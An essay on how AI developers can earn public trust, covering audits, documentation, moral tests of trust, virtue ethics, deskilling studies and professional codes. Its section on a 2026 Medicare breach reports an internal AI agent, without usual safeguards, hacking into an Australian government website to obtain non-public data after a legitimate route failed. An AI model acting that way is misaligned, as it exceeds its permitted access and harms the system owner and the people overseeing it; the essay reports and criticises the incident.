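Knowles and Richards' most surprising claim is that explaining to the public how an AI system works may erode trust. They argue that people take an explanation to mean they have to understand the system to protect themselves, when protecting them should be the job of experts with the power to act. O'Neill's consent forms give this some support. But CK wanted to know why the phone operator had turned her down, and an auditor who checks a firm's average accuracy would not have told her. Knowles and Richards do want the public to be able to challenge AI in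 court, and people can hardly do that without some account of what happened to them.

### Records that an outsider can audit

Knowles and Richards put most weight on documentation. Developers already write documents about the data they trained a system on, the tests it passed and the uses they intend for it. One format, the FactSheet, comes from IBM, where Richards works. People have compared such documents to the nutrition labels on food, but Knowles and Richards doubt that the public could use them in that way. They want outside auditors to read them, in roughly these steps:

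1. Experts and regulators agree what counts as a fact about a system, and which statistics are evidence of something like fairness.
2. Developers record those facts in a standard form.
3. An auditor from outside the company compares the record with the law and can act on what it shows.
4. Decisions about particular systems build up, like case law, so that later auditors can compare a new system with earlier ones.
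5. New cases reveal facts that nobody had thought to record, and the standard form changes.

The second step is the weak point because the company writes the record. An auditor who sees only what the company chose to write down can find gaps in it but can't tell whether it is true, so auditors also need access to the system and its logs. The third step depends on who the auditor is. O'Neill began her lecture with flippant definitions, including the manager's view that a good auditor "comes promptly, signs anything, and goes away", and the third step would fail with an auditor like that.

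A record of the software alone may also leave out how people use it. Knowles and Richards point out that a system can be fair despite a biased component if staff correct for the bias, and unfair even when the component is good. The phone operator's cut-off could have been unreasonable even if Dun & Bradstreet's score was accurate. AI agents are harder to document, because what an agent does depends on its task, its tools and the websites it reaches, and its developer cannot list those in advance.

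### Two tests of whether the trust is deserved

People can also come to trust a bad system in these same ways. Annette Baier proposed a moral test for trust between unequal parties. The relationship is morally decent if each side could, without destroying it, tell the other what it relies on for its confidence that the relationship will last. She called a relationship "morally rotten" if the trusting party relies on threats to keep it going, or if the trusted party relies on concealment.

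Sarah Carter (2020), in *Is trust between AI institutions and the public "morally rotten?"*, applies the test to large technology companies. She infers what Facebook relies on from its behaviour after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which users' data was used for targeted political advertising before the 2016 US election. The writer Shoshana Zuboff thinks Facebook made few changes and waited for its users to forget. If Zuboff is right, Facebook could not admit that it relies on users forgetting without losing their trust, so it fails the test.

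That is one critic's reading of one company's motives, which is weak evidence for judging a whole industry. Carter's view of the public's side is also open to question. She complains that governments rely on making companies liable for harm, which gives only the limited trust found in contracts. Baier's objection to threats gives Carter some support, because liability works by threatening companies with costs. But this threat does not depend on secrecy, since fines work just as well when a regulator tells a company that it is counting on the company's fear of them. Carter wants a warmer relationship than this, but it is not obvious that people need one with a multinational company.

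The political scientist Russell Hardin offered a different standard, encapsulated interest. Under this standard, I have reason to trust you if your interests include mine, typically because you want our relationship to continue. Stamboliev (2026), in *A Democratic View on Trustworthy AI*, uses Hardin's idea to ask whose interests AI systems take into account. Accuracy, robustness, safety and lawfulness are necessary but not enough, because algorithmic discrimination falls disproportionately on women, people of colour and non-binary people. Trusting AI is therefore riskier for some citizens than for others, however reliable the system is. Stamboliev concludes that AI is trustworthy only if it demonstrably encapsulates the interests of the people it affects, above all the vulnerable.

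Hardin's standard is hard to meet for people who are subject to AI without being anyone's customer. Dun & Bradstreet, for example, had no relationship with CK that it needed to protect. Regulation can substitute for such a relationship, because a firm that is fined for every unjust refusal has an interest in treating her properly. The firm then resembles the sexist employer in Ryan's argument, who behaves well only because he fears the law. Its motive need not be secret, since everyone can know about the fines, but its interests include CK's only as long as someone enforces those fines. Knowles and Richards could accept this, because on their account she trusts the enforcement rather than the firm.

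### When the institution has earned distrust

Some people have good reason to distrust the institution itself. *Why we should talk about institutional (dis)trustworthiness and medical machine learning* (De Proost and Pozzi, 2024) begins with a 2019 study by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues. The study examined an algorithm that hospitals across the United States used to allocate care to patients with complex conditions, and found that it referred Black patients for extra help at a considerably lower rate than white patients. When some commentators discussed such patients' lack of trust in medicine, the sociologist Ruha Benjamin answered that the problem was the medical industry's lack of trustworthiness.

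De Proost and Pozzi call this property institutional distrustworthiness, and they explain it by extending Katherine Hawley's account of commitment from people to institutions. Patients who distrust a hospital in this sense are criticizing it morally, and they may be correct. One clear advantage of the extension over Hawley's own view of groups is that it explains why a patient neglected by a hospital may feel wronged and might expect an apology.

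Trust is harder to earn when a hospital does not show how it uses machine learning. Patients cannot tell whether it is keeping its commitments, and staff may believe a score over the patient in front of them. De Proost and Pozzi call the second problem a testimonial injustice, meaning that someone is believed less than they deserve. One of their examples is NarxCare, a program that scores patients on their risk of misusing painkillers, where the institution distrusts the patient first.

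This is a useful correction to Knowles and Richards, who write about "the public" as if its members had all had similar experiences. They trace part of the distrust of AI to old stories about machines that escape human control and to marketing that presents AI as magic. A Black patient may instead be thinking of her last visit to the hospital. De Proost and Pozzi cite a 2023 survey in which Black respondents were less likely than others to choose a diagnostic AI system. The survey cannot show what each of them had in mind, but their choice need not be a mistake. A patient whom a hospital has treated badly may not see a white coat as a sign of safety, and a certificate for the hospital's new software will not change that unless the hospital also treats her better.

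### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an AI agent belonging to OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, broke into a website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Emails and text messages that the government later tabled in parliament show what happened next, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the sequence:

- 19 June: OpenAI has asked an internal agent, without the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent fails to get non-public data from one Australian health agency. It then hacks into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service and retrieves both public and non-public data.
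- 12 August: By this date OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident internally, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs".
- 10 September: OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for tip-offs from the public.
- 11 September: Staff notice the email almost 36 hours after it arrived, in a daily sweep of the inbox.
- 15 September: The agency confirms that the website has a security flaw.

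Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the incident nine days after the email. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records or personal information, and Albanese called the direct effects minor.

All three of Giddens's structures were weak here. The two sides had no agreed way to signal this kind of incident. OpenAI's email described what its model had done on the server, but it went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where nobody noticed it until the next day. Norms were also unclear. Several Australian experts wanted the government to prosecute OpenAI, and Albanese gave no direct answer when reporters asked whether the company had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Power over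 disclosure lay with OpenAI, since Australia learned of the breach when the company chose to write.

Records existed, as Knowles and Richards would want. OpenAI found the breach by searching its own logs, which were good enough to reconstruct the agent's actions nearly two months later. But outsiders could not search those logs, so when the breach came to light depended on OpenAI.

OpenAI then tried to repair the damage by apologising in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), which admits that the company should have handled its response better and has a section on rebuilding trust. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. Pearlman (2026), in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, noted that the chief executive, Sam Altman, did not attend. Knowles and Richards recommend this kind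 of public admission of failure. But Kwon could offer only the company's word that its new safeguards would work, with no outside authority to confirm it.

The government's representatives did little better by O'Neill's standard. Ministers commissioned a rapid review and accepted its 18 recommendations but withheld the full report, which Albanese attributed to national security. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, told Australians, who could not read the report, that it showed the country's cybersecurity was very good and that they should have "an enormous sense of confidence" about it. The government released the tabled emails only after a senator asked for them, but they gave the public far more to judge by. They also show that government staff worried about OpenAI announcing the breach before ministers were ready.

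Australia now plans a dedicated AI regulator that could penalise companies for breaking safety rules, refusing independent checks or failing to report incidents quickly. The AI Safety Institute would assess the models. The review also suggested a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to stop their models from doing harm. These measures would supply much of what was missing in June, but they depend on legislation that the government intends to introduce in 2027. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the published recommendations call for officials to consider reporting deadlines but don't set a rule or a start date. The head of the Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the plan provides for people with the skills to test the models.

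### What three American states would require

Three American states have laws on the largest AI developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report incidents and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027 and, unlike the other two, requires large developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes this as the first such requirement in any state in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

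If these deadlines had applied to the Medicare breach and had run from 12 August, New York's would have expired on 15 August and California's on 27 August. OpenAI wrote to Services Australia on 10 September, 29 days after its security team recorded the incident.

The breach probably would not have counted, though, because its effects were minor. California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, defines a critical safety incident mainly by death, injury or catastrophic harm. It also covers a model that deceives its own developer in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Any report would have gone to the state's Office of Emergency Services, not to Canberra.

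A deadline that runs from discovery also does not limit the time before discovery, which in this case was up to 54 days. A company that rarely searches its logs will discover few incidents, so it will rarely miss the deadline. An annual audit like Illinois's could help if the auditor asks how quickly the company reviews its agents' actions.

These laws do more for O'Neill's first job than for her second. They give developers a reason to be careful, but California keeps individual incident reports out of its public records and plans to publish only anonymised yearly summaries. This is reasonable, because a detailed report on a security flaw could help the next attacker. But it means Californians can learn that incidents happen, but not which company had them or what it did next.

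### Oversight that wins undeserved trust

Visible regulation might make people trust AI that does not deserve it. Knowles and Richards think that the effort to earn trust makes an organisation more trustworthy. This is true only if the public can tell whether an organisation is trustworthy or just looks it, because a company that merely wants to be trusted will find it easier to acquire the signs of trustworthiness. Auditors approved the accounts of Enron, for example, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. O'Neill says that forms of audit that encourage trust in the untrustworthy are not worth having.

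The objection does not defeat the institutional approach, but it affects what the public should look for. A certificate is evidence of trustworthiness only to the extent that an untrustworthy company would have failed to get it. People with no technical knowledge can ask how many systems a scheme has rejected, who pays the auditors, and what happened to the last company that broke the rules. The answers are the kind of evidence O'Neill wants accountability to provide, and Knowles and Richards can welcome them because none requires the public to understand an algorithm. They are not conclusive, since a scheme may have rejected no systems because only careful companies applied.

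Honest oversight may even reduce trust for a while. A regulator that publishes every failure will make AI look worse than one that publishes none, so a government that wants its citizens to adopt AI may prefer the second. Judging regulators by polls of public trust would then favor the wrong one. O'Neill would rather have research on whether a given form of accountability improves conduct, though she admits this is much harder than running a survey.

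She also doubts that more rules are always the remedy. No rule can settle how to apply it in every case, and adding rules does not help, because people have to interpret those too. With too many rules, staff may attend only to compliance or learn to game the system. In August 2026, people at OpenAI knew that one of their agents had broken into a foreign government's website. No rule clearly covered the case, so they had to decide whom to tell and how soon.

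## What good character adds to rules and incentives

Some ethicists think trustworthy AI depends on the virtues of the people who make it as well as on the rules they work under. In philosophy, a virtue is a stable disposition to perceive, feel and act well. Before OpenAI could report the Medicare breach, for example, somebody had to notice that Australians would want to know, care enough to act, and choose the right person to tell.

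The people who write rules cannot foresee every situation, and staff can game the rules, as O'Neill warned. If a checklist requires a fairness test, for example, a developer can pick whichever measure of fairness the system happens to pass. Penalties can even make conduct worse. In *AI virtues* (2020), the ethicist Thilo Hagendorff cites a study by the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini in which Israeli day-care centres began fining parents who collected their children late. More parents then came late, apparently because they now saw the fine as the price of extra childcare. The fine was small, though, and a penalty that could close a company would be harder to treat as a price, so the study is a reason to avoid weak incentives rather than to give up on incentives altogether.

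### How virtues form, according to Vallor

Shannon Vallor set out the theory behind her 2017 essay in a book, *Technology and the Virtues*. In its introduction, *Envisioning the good life in the 21st century and beyond* (Vallor, 2016), she argues that new technology makes the future too hard to foresee for the two main modern theories of ethics to give much guidance. Immanuel Kant told people to act only on principles they could will everyone to follow. But someone deciding whether she can will a world of constant surveillance has to know who would hold the recordings and how they would use them. Utilitarians tell people to choose whatever produces the most happiness, which requires probabilities that nobody has. Vallor proposes instead to cultivate people who can respond well to whatever happens.

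This argument is weaker than it seems. Virtuous people also have to guess at consequences, and some rules need little foresight. A rule such as "Tell the owner when your agent breaks into a website" would have covered the Medicare case without any theory of character. But someone has to think of such a rule, and decide how to apply it when the owner is hard to identify or an announcement would help other attackers.

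People acquire virtues through practice. Vallor (2013), in *The Future of Military Virtue*, uses honesty as an example. Learners first copy someone who is already honest. After enough repetition they see for themselves why honesty is good, and telling the truth becomes easier. Eventually they know whom to tell, when, how, and how much. Aristotle called this judgement *phronesis*, or practical wisdom, and thought it coordinates all the other virtues. An engineer who has it would tell a clinic about a skin scanner's errors on dark skin before the clinic buys the scanner, in words a doctor can use.

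Being able to do this is a moral skill, which Vallor considers necessary for virtue but not sufficient. Aristotle held that virtue also requires choosing good acts for their own sake and from a settled character. An engineer who explains the scanner's limits clearly, but only when a lawyer is in the room, has the skill but not the virtue.

Vallor draws on Aristotle, Confucius and Buddhism to list twelve "technomoral" virtues: honesty, self-control, humility, justice, courage, empathy, care, civility, flexibility, perspective, magnanimity and wisdom. Most are old virtues adapted to new conditions. Courage, for instance, becomes "intelligent fear and hope" about emerging technologies, as Santa Clara University's *Virtue Ethics on the Cusp of Virtual Reality* reports. The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews praises Vallor's *Technology and the Virtues* but finds its framework highly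 abstract. The reviewer also points out that people learn virtue from examples they trust, which have become harder to identify as communities have broken up. This is a serious problem for AI, because a young engineer's most visible role models may be the founders of the companies Vallor wants to improve.

### Trustworthiness as a virtue

The philosopher Nancy Potter, who supplied Ryan's example of the sexist employer, holds that trustworthiness is itself a virtue. In *How Can I Be Trusted?* (2002), she describes trustworthy people as those whose character lets others count on them to look after what is entrusted to them. What this requires depends on their relationship to the person trusting them and on other virtues, such as justice. On this view, an engineer who hides a scanner's faults out of loyalty to a manager is not trustworthy, because the loyalty is unjust to patients.

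Karen Jones objected that trustworthiness cannot be a virtue, because nobody can be required to show a vice, yet people sometimes have to be untrustworthy. This happens when two people count on someone to do incompatible things, as when the engineer's manager expects silence but the patients expect a warning. Potter can reply that letting the manager down is not a vice if the manager had no right to the engineer's silence. This reply is less convincing if both claims are legitimate, as when an engineer has promised to keep a customer's data confidential and another customer needs it to diagnose a dangerous fault.

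Potter's view explains why people want more than a good record from those who hold power over them. A disposition should carry over to new situations, which a record doesn't cover. But her view applies only to people. Simion and Kelp reject it as an account of trustworthy AI because a diagnostic program may have no character.

### Hagendorff's virtues for AI practitioners

Hagendorff wanted a shorter list than Vallor's, for AI researchers, engineers and managers. He took the principles that recur in surveys of AI ethics guidelines and asked which disposition would make a person likely to meet each one. Four basic virtues covered them all. He added two more to help people overcome the biases and pressures that stop them from acting on the first four.

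| Virtue | What it leads a practitioner to do | What it supports or counters |
|---|---|---|
| Justice | Avoid prejudice, and use AI only where its use is fair | Supports fairness and diversity |
| Honesty | Disclose data sources, shortcomings and mistakes | Supports transparency |
| Responsibility | Feel answerable for results, even when many people contributed | Supports accountability |
| Care | Notice other people's needs and avoid harming them | Supports safety and privacy |
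| Prudence | Recognise one's own biases and excuses | Counters self-serving judgement and favouritism |
| Fortitude | Speak up, or insist on a trial before release | Counters pressure from peers, bosses and deadlines |

Hagendorff writes that a just person will "automatically" be motivated to build systems that do not discriminate. But motivation is not enough, because a fair-minded team could still train a skin scanner almost entirely on pale skin if those were the images it had. Hagendorff partly allows for this by also asking practitioners to learn technical remedies. In *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), he had called for new laws and independent audits alongside virtue, so he does not expect character to replace regulation.

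To cultivate the virtues, he suggests, among other things, that practitioners commit publicly to particular ideals, discuss difficult cases with colleagues, and have time to read and think. Managers should set an example, reduce stress and time pressure, and welcome outside criticism. He also expects hiring more women to be one of the most effective measures, citing research in which women were less tolerant of unethical conduct than men. But there are better reasons to hire women, because an average difference between groups is a poor guide to any one applicant's conduct, and men should also be expected to behave ethically.

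*The Socratic Dialogue as a Method for Virtue Ethics in AI* (Wilders, Martínez de Rituerto de Troya and Dobbe, 2025) describes a small trial of one of these ideas with seven employees of a Dutch bank that uses AI to detect fraud and terrorist financing. A professional facilitator led them for about two and a half hours through a real dilemma from their work, under the question "To what extent do we want a machine to track down crime?" In a productive disagreement, some thought empathy essential for judging whether someone is a criminal, while others wanted to allow it only when the machine was uncertain.

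Wilders and colleagues conclude that the dialogue cultivated practical wisdom and fortitude. They inferred this by interpreting notes of the conversation, in which nobody had named either virtue. But they did not measure either virtue before or after the session, had no comparison group, and did not follow the participants back to work. The session shows that bank staff can reason carefully about their work when given an afternoon to do so, but not whether they treated wrongly flagged customers any better afterwards.

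### Can a company have a character?

The public deals with companies and agencies more than with engineers. An institution's character often differs from the sum of its members' characters, so a company can be dishonest even if most people in it are honest. Similarly, a committee of cautious people can be careless when deciding whether to release an AI system. If each member assumes that someone else has read the test results, the committee may approve a dangerous system.

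Miranda Fricker gave a different account in her 2010 essay *Can There Be Institutional Virtues?*, which builds on Margaret Gilbert's work on joint commitment. People commit jointly when each openly shows the others that they are ready to act together. None can then withdraw alone, and each can reproach the rest for falling short. For Fricker, a group has a virtue if its members jointly commit to a good motive or end and the group reliably achieves what it aims at. The release committee would be careful if its members had committed to one another to check every test result and did so, even if some of them were careless in their private lives.

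This differs from the commitments that De Proost and Pozzi attribute to hospitals. A hospital owes its patients care whether or not its staff have committed to one another to provide it. Fricker's account explains what happens inside a hospital that keeps that commitment well. It fits a committee or a clinic better than a multinational with thousands of employees, most of whom have never met. New employees agree to do a job, but they probably don't commit to a shared motive by signing a contract. A large company may therefore not count as careful on this account, even if some of its teams do.

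In *After Virtue* (1981), Alasdair MacIntyre explained why good teams can find it hard to stay good. He distinguished a practice, such as chess or medicine, from the institutions that house it. A practice has internal goods, such as the satisfaction of a fine chess game or a correct diagnosis, which people can get only by doing it well. Money, status and power are external goods, which people can get in many other ways, including by cheating. According to a Technoccult review (2018), Vallor's book adopts and extends MacIntyre's idea of internal goods.

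Medicine could not last long without hospitals, and hospitals need money. But the pursuit of money can corrupt medicine, for instance if managers reward doctors for seeing patients quickly. MacIntyre thought that practices could resist this corruption only if the people in them were just, courageous and truthful. Most advanced AI research depends on institutions even more than medicine does, because few people can afford the computers it requires.

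His account has an awkward consequence for AI, however. An engineer may love the work for its own sake, and the satisfaction may come from building a model that does something no model has done before. That satisfaction does not necessarily depend on keeping the public safe. Engineers who resist their company's commercial demands may still build something dangerous because it fascinates them. For love of the work to protect the public, AI developers would first have to agree that a system which harms people is bad engineering, as doctors agree that a treatment which harms patients is bad medicine.

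### Character and the situation

Some psychologists and philosophers doubt that character explains much of what people do. In 1973, John Darley and Daniel Batson sent forty theology students one at a time to give a talk in another building. On the way, each passed a man slumped in a doorway, coughing. Of the students who had time to spare, 63 per cent offered help, compared with 10 per cent of those who had been told they were late. Students who were about to speak on the parable of the Good Samaritan were not significantly more likely to help than the others. The philosophers Gilbert Harman and John Doris argued from experiments like this that few people, if any, have the stable traits that virtue ethics requires.

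The experiment was small and observed each student only once. A person's honesty may predict their behavior over ten years even if it is a poor guide to what they do on one afternoon. Virtue ethicists can add that they never thought virtue was common, and that a few students did stop despite being late. Hagendorff, who cites this research, says the purpose of fortitude is to resist such pressures. But naming whatever made some students stop does not show that a company can teach it. Some of the other research he cites is weaker still. He draws on the theory that self-control is a resource people use up, but when 23 laboratories repeated a standard experiment on it in 2016, they found almost no effect.

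A better reply is that people create many of these situations. In an AI company, someone sets the release date and decides whether an engineer who finds a fault at the last minute gets another week. The character of those people matters more than the average employee's because their decisions create the conditions everyone else works in. If Darley and Batson were right, a manager who wants considerate engineers should first set a schedule that doesn't rush them.

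### What outsiders can see

Even if engineers have excellent character, the public cannot see it. Hagendorff thinks people will trust practitioners with a reputation for virtue and quickly forgive their mistakes. But a company can build such a reputation through publicity, and a careless company would also want its mistakes forgiven quickly.

Vallor answers that character shows in conduct. In a 2022 interview with the Carnegie Council, she rejected the common excuse "That's not who I am", because for a virtue ethicist people are what they repeatedly do. Outsiders can look for things a company does to its own disadvantage, such as delaying a profitable product or reporting a fault that nobody else had found. CK, for example, could see that she had to go back to court after winning her case against Dun & Bradstreet.

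The public has only patchy evidence of a company's character, because most of what a company does happens out of sight and a dishonest company can afford a few expensive gestures. Good character can make an organisation more trustworthy without helping the public much to recognise that it is, so people still need the audits and records discussed by O'Neill and by Knowles and Richards. Character also matters to audits and records, since an honest engineer writes down test results that a dishonest one would leave out.

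### Who gets the blame

Appeals to virtue may also make employees responsible for their employer's choices. If a company rushes out a faulty product, it can blame its engineers for lacking fortitude. Hagendorff's example of fortitude is an employee who insists on a trial when managers want to release a risky product as fast as possible. That employee may have a mortgage and a visa that depends on the job, while the managers face no comparable test of courage.

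The blog A Future Worth Thinking About admires Vallor's book but makes a related complaint, that it leaves out economic and political resistance from people who profit from things as they are and will oppose a more thoughtful society. Vallor has since conceded much of this. In the Carnegie Council interview, she said that an ethics of individual virtue "doesn't cut it" for problems that cross borders and need collective decisions.

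Hagendorff also asks companies to change their climate, workload and leadership, but these are only recommendations, and a company could buy the ethics training and skip the rest. Wilders and colleagues accept that dialogue alone cannot undo unequal power or bad incentives, and suggest leaving senior managers out of early sessions so that others can speak freely. This may produce a better conversation, but the people with the most influence over the bank's systems would miss it. An employer that asks its staff for courage should first reduce the need for it, for example by protecting people who report problems.

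### Does judgement fade without use?

If virtue needs practice, machines that take over decisions could weaken it. Vallor calls this moral deskilling. She first applied the idea to soldiers, who might lose the ability to judge when force is justified if automated weapons make those judgements for them. She thinks the danger remains even when a human supervises the machine and can step in. In *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (Vallor, 2014), she extends the argument to social media and robots, and says technology could also improve people's moral skills.

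Whether deskilling happens in a particular job is, as Vallor says, an empirical question. Not everyone expects it. Rebera and Wood (2025) argue that soldiers still need the martial virtues, and cite the moral conduct of drone pilots in Ukraine. But those pilots still make many decisions themselves, so their conduct is also consistent with Vallor's theory. Hovd's *Tools of war and virtue* (2022) treats the structure of military institutions as a source of ethical deskilling, which suggests that removing the technology would not be enough to prevent it.

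The best-known evidence comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced AI in late 2021. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The AI marks possible growths on the screen. The clinics then used it on some days and not on others, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

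Before the clinics introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of examinations (226 of 795). Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4 per cent of the examinations they did without AI (145 of 648). This fall of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) is unlikely to be due to chance alone, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

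AI may still not have caused it. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. The clinics did 1,382 examinations in the second period, with and without AI, compared with 795 in the first. The later patients may have differed in unrecorded ways, and busier doctors may have hurried. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long the doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they do most of the inspection. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination hardly changed.

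Detection with AI was 25.3 per cent, which was also lower than the doctors' old rate without it. This is odd if the patients in the two periods were alike, since randomised trials have generally found that AI raises detection. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that those trials may have exaggerated the benefit, because doctors used to AI did worse without it in the comparison group. A change in the patients would also explain these figures.

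Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors were still regularly working without it. They did 648 examinations without AI in the second period, compared with 795 in the first, and the researchers left out each clinic's first 100 examinations after AI arrived. Doctors with an average of nearly 28 years' experience seem unlikely to have lost a skill in three months while still using it so often. Budzyń and colleagues propose instead that people who get used to such help become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. This is closer to a change in disposition than a loss of skill, and regular days without AI might not prevent it.

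Later evidence points the other way. The 2026 editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls a study by Okumura and colleagues "a reassuring signal" for colonoscopy with AI. Doctors might learn where to look from the marks on the screen. Both findings could be right if doctors lose concentration at first but learn over a longer period, or if the clinics used AI differently. Budzyń and colleagues want randomised trials in which the same doctors work under both conditions.

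Finding growths in a bowel is also not moral judgement, so the Polish study supports Vallor only by analogy. It is evidence that experienced professionals may do worse without a machine they have come to expect. The *TWCF Project Description*, a research plan from the Australian National University, says society cannot wait for a long-term study of moral skill and proposes psychological experiments instead. These will be harder to design than a study that counts adenomas. A bank that wanted to know whether its fraud software had made its staff less fair, for example, would first have to agree on what to count.

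## What professional codes promise and whether they change conduct

In a professional code, an occupation's professional body states the duties its members owe to the public, to clients and to one another. People who cannot see an engineer's character can still read what engineers as a group have promised. Doctors and lawyers have had such codes for more than a century, and computing societies wrote theirs later. In an experiment published in 2018, showing one of these codes to software developers made no detectable difference to their decisions.

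### How a code could produce trust

The philosopher Paula Boddington studied professional codes for a University of Oxford project on AI ethics and in her book *Towards a Code of Ethics for Artificial Intelligence* (2017). In the project's account, professionals have power over their clients because they have knowledge and resources that clients lack, and bad work can be disastrous, as when a bridge collapses. A patient cannot check her surgeon's technique, so surgeons jointly promise to keep their skills up to date, be honest, obey the law and avoid harm. The profession teaches these duties to newcomers and disciplines members who break them, in serious cases by ending their careers.

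Publishing the duties gives the patient a standard to cite in a complaint. It also makes the surgeon's commitment explicit, and on Katherine Hawley's account a broken commitment is what justifies distrust. Teaching makes the surgeon more likely to know the standard, and discipline gives the surgeon a reason to keep to it even when that is hard. Without discipline, the patient would have to take the profession's word that its members behave well. The Oxford project warns that a code can become window dressing, because having one helps raise an occupation's status.

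### What the ACM asks of its members

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), an international society of computing professionals, adopted its current code on 22 June 2018. Members agree to abide by it, according to the society's magazine, *Communications of the ACM*. The code makes the public good "always the primary consideration" (ACM, 2018). Its principle that members should use their skills to benefit society had not changed since 1992 (Xconomy, *New Ethics Code Urges Tech Firms and Coders To Avoid Harming Society*, 2018).

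The code defines harm as negative consequences, especially significant and unjust ones. Members who cause harm by accident must undo or limit it as far as they can. Members who build harm into a system on purpose must make sure the harm is ethically justified. Members must also report signs of risk, and may have to "blow the whistle" if their leaders do nothing. They should check the facts first, because careless reports also do harm.

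The code has a separate warning that members should take "extraordinary care" over the risks of machine learning. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, its makers must reassess it frequently or not deploy it. On a strict reading, this requirement applies to every general-purpose model now on sale.

Other principles fit the cases of CK and the Medicare breach quite closely. Under the ACM code, even careful decision processes should offer a way to seek redress, which CK got only by going to court. Members should also make sure that people affected by a data breach hear about it promptly and clearly. An ACM member at OpenAI in August 2026 would have had good reason to think this covered the Australian government, though the code sets no deadline. But members should also respect trade secrets, and an engineer at Dun & Bradstreet could have cited that principle to justify telling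 CK nothing.

ACM says its code is "not an algorithm for solving ethical problems" and publishes worked examples. In one, a fictional web host called Rogue Services shelters spammers and criminals and ignores every request to stop. A security team writes a self-spreading program to destroy the criminals' services. ACM judges this consistent with the code, provided the team takes precautions to protect Rogue's innocent customers. Another careful member might refuse, because such a program could spread to other networks. The public therefore can't predict from the code alone what a given member would do.

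ACM's remedies for violations are mild. Members who notice a violation "should consider" reporting it, which may lead to remedial action under a separate enforcement policy. The code treats violations as inconsistent with membership, but programmers can keep working in the field after leaving ACM.

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which had more than 400,000 members in 2016, has a much shorter code. Xconomy quotes its call to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public". The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a society for AI researchers, adapted ACM's code in January 2019, mostly by changing "computing professionals" to "AI professionals". AAAI is more explicit about penalties, which include suspension and expulsion.

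One of AAAI's changes to the ACM code weakens it. ACM tells members to use personal information only for legitimate ends and without violating anyone's rights, whereas AAAI tells them to use it lawfully. AAAI keeps the duties to get consent for automatic data collection and to let people correct their data. Still, the looser rule is an odd one for AI researchers to accept, because AI systems often learn from personal data and the law may allow uses that people would reasonably object to.

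### Why AI fits the model poorly

Professional codes are based on the assumption that professionals control what they make. In 2016 the University of Oxford project doubted that AI developers have this control, because they may not fully understand how a learning system reaches its results or be able to predict what it will do. Most codes cover the conduct of professionals and the effects of their products, but an AI code must also cover the behaviour of the machine. The project concluded that the difference in power between professionals and the public shrinks in some respects, because the professionals do not fully understand the systems either.

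Developers' ignorance of how their models work probably doesn't give the public any more power. A company that doesn't understand its own model still decides whether to release it, and CK would have been no better off if Dun & Bradstreet's engineers had understood her score as little as she did. But their ignorance does change which promises developers can honestly make. The maker of a skin scanner cannot promise that the scanner will never miss a melanoma on dark skin, but it can promise to test for such misses and publish the results.

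AI is also too broad for the usual kind of professional code. A medical code deals with health, but an AI code would have to cover areas as different as credit, warfare and friendship. No single professional body could enforce an AI code, although many people who work on AI belong to engineering bodies such as the IEEE. The University of Oxford project describes general statements such as the Asilomar Principles, a list that AI researchers and others drew up in 2017, as possible benchmarks that may have little impact on anyone who chooses to ignore them.

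Brent Mittelstadt, another Oxford ethicist, made the comparison with medicine in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019). Dozens of organisations had by then published principles for AI, and these resembled the classic principles of medical ethics, such as avoiding harm and respecting people's autonomy. Mittelstadt argued that medicine can make such principles work because it has several things that AI development lacks:

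- Common aims and fiduciary duties: doctors and patients both want the patient to get well, and doctors have a fiduciary duty, meaning that they must put the patient's interests first. AI developers mostly work for companies whose interests may conflict with those of the people their systems affect.
- A professional history: doctors have argued for centuries about what a good doctor does, and have left a record of codes and cases. AI developers come from many disciplines and have no such shared tradition.
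- Methods for applying principles: hospitals have ethics committees and established ways to review difficult cases. AI developers have few proven ways to turn a word like "fairness" into a design decision.
- Enforcement: a negligent doctor can lose a lawsuit and the right to practise. AI developers rarely face either.

The conflict of interests, plain in CK's case, is the hardest of these differences to remove. A legislature can create penalties and a tradition can develop, but a lender and a borrower will still want different things from a credit score, so an engineer cannot put both first.

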